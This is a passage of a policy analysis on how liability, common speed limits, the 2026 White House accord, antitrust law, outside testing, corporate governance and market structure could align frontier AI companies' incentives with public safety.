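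Other things changed at the same time. In 2023 companies gave up almost nothing by promising to pause, since no model was near the level that would have required it. By 2026 models were approaching those levels, and a company might have abandoned its promise for that reason alone, even without rivals. The caution in the autumn could have been a response to the summer's break-ins. It could also have been a response to the listing, since a company that sells itself as the safe one benefits from looking careful to new shareholders, although Anthropic had disclosed the delay before the listing. Five decisions by two companies are too few to separate these causes.

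Anthropic's decisions in February 2026 are the most useful to compare because growth and rivalry were the same for all of them. The company gave up a promise, kept a lucrative model, Mythos, off the general market, and in the same period was refusing the Pentagon's demand to remove safeguards. Neither growth nor competition can explain why it was less strict in the first decision than in the other two. One difference is that the promise could have forced the company to stop at an unknown time and at an unknown cost, whereas it could end the restriction on Mythos whenever it liked. Anthropic seems to have been willing to lose money for the sake of caution as long as it could decide each time how much to lose.

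The delay may provide a cleaner test. Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. If a rival releases a clearly better model before then, Anthropic's competitive position will be much worse, though its growth will have changed little since November. It will then have to choose between starting on time and extending the delay.

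## Arrangements meant to keep the two interests together

Anthropic can extend its training delay for as long as it likes, but its rivals don't have to wait. Governments, companies and campaigners have suggested many ways to reduce what companies lose by being cautious or increase what they lose by being careless. Each addresses one cause of the gap between a company's interests and the public's, and can leave the others in place.

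### Paying for harm

Liability makes a company take into account harm that would otherwise fall only on outsiders. There is some evidence that this works, since the link between pressure to meet profit forecasts and workplace injuries was weaker in US states where employers pay more compensation. But a company can't pay more than it has, and liability is less effective when managers misjudge the danger, as Boeing's managers did.

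The US government may be able to use existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law and polices deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A White House task force is also considering whether existing liability laws cover AI companies' conduct. The task force has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

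The American nuclear power industry has an insurance scheme that gives companies a stake in one another's safety. If an accident at a plant costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of every reactor in the country have to contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor.

Suppose five AI developers each promised to pay 20 towards any disaster that cost 100. A developer whose carelessness raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point causes an expected harm of 1 and bears 0.2 of it. If 20 is all it has, that is no more than it would bear without the scheme. But its four rivals now bear the other 0.8, which gives them a reason to monitor it. The scheme makes the developer more careful only if its rivals can inspect and punish it.

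### A speed limit for everyone

A rule that applies to every developer removes the competitive disadvantage of going slowly. If all of them have to test for three months, none loses customers to the others by testing. In Gan's model, such a rule does far more good than one developer's restraint.

Gan argues that a voluntary pledge to keep to the same pace would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again once the others had slowed down. A secret head start would still improve its chance of winning. Many New York garages cheated even though they all faced the same inspection rules.

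Somebody therefore has to check that companies comply. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. In September, Amodei suggested a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on the agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions, so an inspector would have to be inside the company to tell the difference.

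A rule that bound only American companies would also reduce their lead over China. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to compulsory testing for this reason, according to Fortune (2026), and called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. If the lead is six to twelve months, as Amodei estimates, a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use each new model for research would take up at most half of it.

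The New Indian Express also describes a model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leading country pauses while the one behind sprints to catch up. The country behind stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more, but not when its chip supply is cut. The article criticizes Amodei's essay for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident reports with Beijing.

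### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

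The accord lists four layers of controls and audits. During training and use, each company should monitor its models' alignment and their abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and make sure that the models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check them independently. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

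The companies also promise to meet regularly to set standards. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a clause that leaves legal requirements for later: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The accord isn't legally binding, as The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge, and doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test.

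Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each company remains free to choose its speed. Audits may lead companies to spend more on safety, but developers in Gan's model respond to better safety by going faster. If each developer had to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, they would raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with about 4% under a common rule with the same safety spending.

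The model may understate how much higher safety spending would reduce the danger. It ignores sales during the race, so developers can spend 25% of their computing power on safety and 75% on capabilities, leaving none for customers. Real companies need sales income. If they kept 45% of their computing power for customers, as in Gan's starting scenario, and still spent 25% on safety, they could spend only 30% on capability research, and the danger would fall further. But the accord doesn't require any minimum spending on safety.

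The developers in Gan's model also choose their pace once and can't react to one another, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back more readily when they see their rivals doing the same. Audits could show companies whether their rivals are holding back if the rivals' results were available to them, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish those results. The companies could share them at their regular meetings, though meetings between competitors can raise antitrust problems.

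### Slowing down together

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they offer. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, hoping to represent other subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

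*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint relies largely on the events of 12 September. That day Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but object to the "shortcut" of agreeing to do it together.

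Companies that slow down separately for the same reason don't break this law, so the plaintiffs have to show that the public statements amounted to an agreement. Anthropic's behaviour doesn't help them, since it released a new model four days after they sued.

Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

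Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, also suggested that existing law was sufficient and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that he alluded to a 2014 statement in which the antitrust agencies reassured companies that wanted to share information about cyberattacks. That statement covers technical matters, such as the signs of an attack and ways to block it, but not necessarily an agreement about how fast to develop models or when to release them.

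Such an agreement would be harder to defend. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could see it as a way to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover it.

Suppose a joint slowdown costs 50 million subscribers $30 each, or $1.5 billion, and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, which is worth $10 billion. Society gains, but a court that considers only the effects on competition would count the $1.5 billion and ignore the $10 billion. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from competing on price and claimed that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

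In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether safety agreements between AI companies needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). For example, the Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One expert said industries had long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because an agency can withdraw it more easily than Congress can amend a law.

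The Chamber chose the experts, who answered anonymously, but they came from across the political spectrum. One expert thought developers had already shown that their incentives wouldn't keep the public safe and wanted the government to regulate them directly. A law that set the pace for every company would also avoid the antitrust problem, because companies obeying it wouldn't be making an agreement with each other.

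### Why companies ask for regulation

In June, Amodei called for compulsory testing of advanced models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, and several had done so by September.

In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model, companies can sincerely want regulation. When too many firms are racing, each expects to lose money but would lose even more by dropping out alone, so a rule that stopped them all would leave every firm better off. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, but in this model regulation would spare them the losses from racing.

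Critics think regulation would protect the leading companies from cheaper rivals. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, raised a similar objection. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit.

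Fixed costs are one way this can happen. If complying with a rule costs $50 million a year, that is about 0.14% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million.

The newsletter aicentral, in *Incumbent Advantage*, applies this criticism to the accord. It says every frontier developer already has safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If Congress turned the four layers into law, the companies that signed would already comply, while smaller developers would have to build all of this from scratch.

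A speed limit on AI development could also favour the leading company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. If all the companies slowed equally, Anthropic would keep its lead.

A company can want both to escape a dangerous race and to have fewer competitors, so its motives are hard to establish. The details of the rule it asks for are better evidence, because a developer that wants only to end the race has no reason to insist on expensive paperwork for companies whose models are far behind the frontier. The accord is inconclusive by that test. It requires less of the companies than they had publicly demanded, but the administration had repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation, so they may have signed the strongest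 agreement on offer.

### How nuclear operators policed themselves

Industries sometimes police themselves when one member's failure could ruin the others. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that other nuclear operators feared the next accident could end their industry, however well they ran their own plants. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

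The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sets standards and inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff on loan from other operators. It doesn't publish the grades it gives plants, but it shows them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the chief executive responsible for a badly run plant has to face the others.

Companies running nuclear plants risked more than embarrassment. Their mutual insurer required them to belong to INPO, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. In 1987 the commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the owner's management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

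Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so the drop can't be credited to INPO alone.

Self-policing has worked less well without penalties. The American chemical industry adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care after a 1984 leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies that hadn't joined.

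AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' fears, since Anthropic warns in its prospectus that an incident at any company could damage the whole industry. But most American electricity companies in 1979 were local monopolies that could pass their costs on to customers, so an operator lost no business by teaching another to run its plant safely. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector on loan from a rival might learn valuable secrets.

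### Outside testers for AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led body to test advanced models. He compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which most American brokerage firms must join and which can fine or expel them. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body in September.

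OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Musk suggested that rivals, including three or four Chinese companies, test one another's models before release. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft, has a section on audits by independent verification organisations.

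All of these would make carelessness easier to see. Business customers could then avoid careless suppliers, and developers that were holding back could check that their rivals were doing the same.

But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants common standards of measurement, a way to report failed tests to the people they affect, and a duty to fix the problems.

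Testers also need to be independent. The accord doesn't stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors, as borrowers do with credit rating agencies. A body run jointly by the leading companies might instead be too strict with outsiders. The newsletter aicentral points out in *The "Safety" Cartel* that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market.

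If three leading companies run the tests and a fourth submits a cheaper model, each month of delay protects the sales of all three. The nuclear plant operators in INPO had much less to gain from one another's failures. Brokers do compete with each other, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises their self-regulatory authority and can overturn its decisions.

### Who controls the company

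A company's legal form can protect its managers from financial pressure. The directors of a public benefit corporation may put its public purpose ahead of profit in a particular decision, but the law rarely forces them to. Under Delaware law, which covers both Anthropic and OpenAI's business, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit and public purpose, so people harmed by an unsafe model can't sue on this ground. In a listed company, shareholders need as little as $2 million of shares to sue.

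OpenAI's charitable foundation owns about a quarter of the business but appoints its directors and can remove them. When the company reorganised in 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, in safety and security decisions.

OpenAI's history suggests that such control can be hard to use. In November 2023, the board of its non-profit, which then controlled the company, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. The board had accused him of a lack of candour and had not openly made safety the issue. But a board that tried to stop a lucrative release could face the same threat from staff.

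Anthropic's prospectus describes several classes of shares, which Mowshowitz sets out.

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | Votes on ordinary matters |
| F | The founders, who share a single share | 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election of directors who together make up most of the board |
| E | Employees, mainly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity | Votes on special matters |
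| N | Google, Amazon and a charitable fund | No votes unless the holder sells the shares, when they become Class A |

The trust's shares give it no claim on the company's profits, so it gains nothing directly from a risky release. But the founders and employees together can overrule it. The founders' share will eventually expire, and the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

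The founders keep their 50.1% however many new shares the company issues, so investors can't outvote them to make releases faster or slower. Anthropic's caution therefore depends on its founders' judgement, which outsiders can't easily correct.

It also does nothing about competition, since founders who sincerely want to go slowly still lose ground to faster rivals. Anthropic gave this as its reason for dropping its promise to pause. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators but won't otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does.

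### Fewer developers, a public developer or open research

Governments could also change how many developers there are. Gan's model strongly favours fewer.

| Number of developers | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the most dangerous period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
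| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A single developer behaves as it would under a common rule, because it has no competitors and takes into account all the danger to the industry. The figures are based on the assumption that adding a developer doesn't by itself add danger. If each new developer adds a fixed amount of danger, developers don't necessarily race harder as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

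Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also find that the race is safer when fewer developers hold a given stock of resources. If they are right, a barrier against new competitors could make the race safer even if the leading companies had asked for it out of greed. But in Polborn's earlier model, two developers are usually more dangerous than many, so a merger that left two might be the worst outcome. A monopoly would end the domestic race, but the remaining company could charge higher prices and grow careless because its customers had no alternative. It would also have great power over everyone, and foreign developers would still be racing.

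A cautious public developer is another possibility. Support for it comes from models in which a large lead lets a developer take more care over safety. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a big enough subsidy to one developer always works, but a moderate one to a careful developer often makes things worse. A public developer roughly level with the private ones might therefore add to the danger.

Public ownership also doesn't guarantee caution. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove safeguards, and Trump said at the signing of the accord that "Whoever wins super intelligence wins". A government that believed this could use taxpayers' money to enter its own developer in the race.

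Gan's model also supports immediate publication of every developer's capability findings, which removes both the contest to be first and the harm that developers otherwise leave out of their decisions. When three developers share their findings, extra research by one adds a third as much to everyone's progress, and a third as much danger, as the same extra research by all three. Each developer therefore weighs the benefit against the danger as the whole industry would, and all three slow to the pace of the common rule.

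Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. They could help criminals, and nobody could take them back. A developer that immediately gave away every discovery might struggle to pay for the next one, but the model ignores sales, so this problem doesn't arise in it. Publishing only safety findings would remove most of these risks, but each developer would still have a reason to hurry because it could get ahead of the others.
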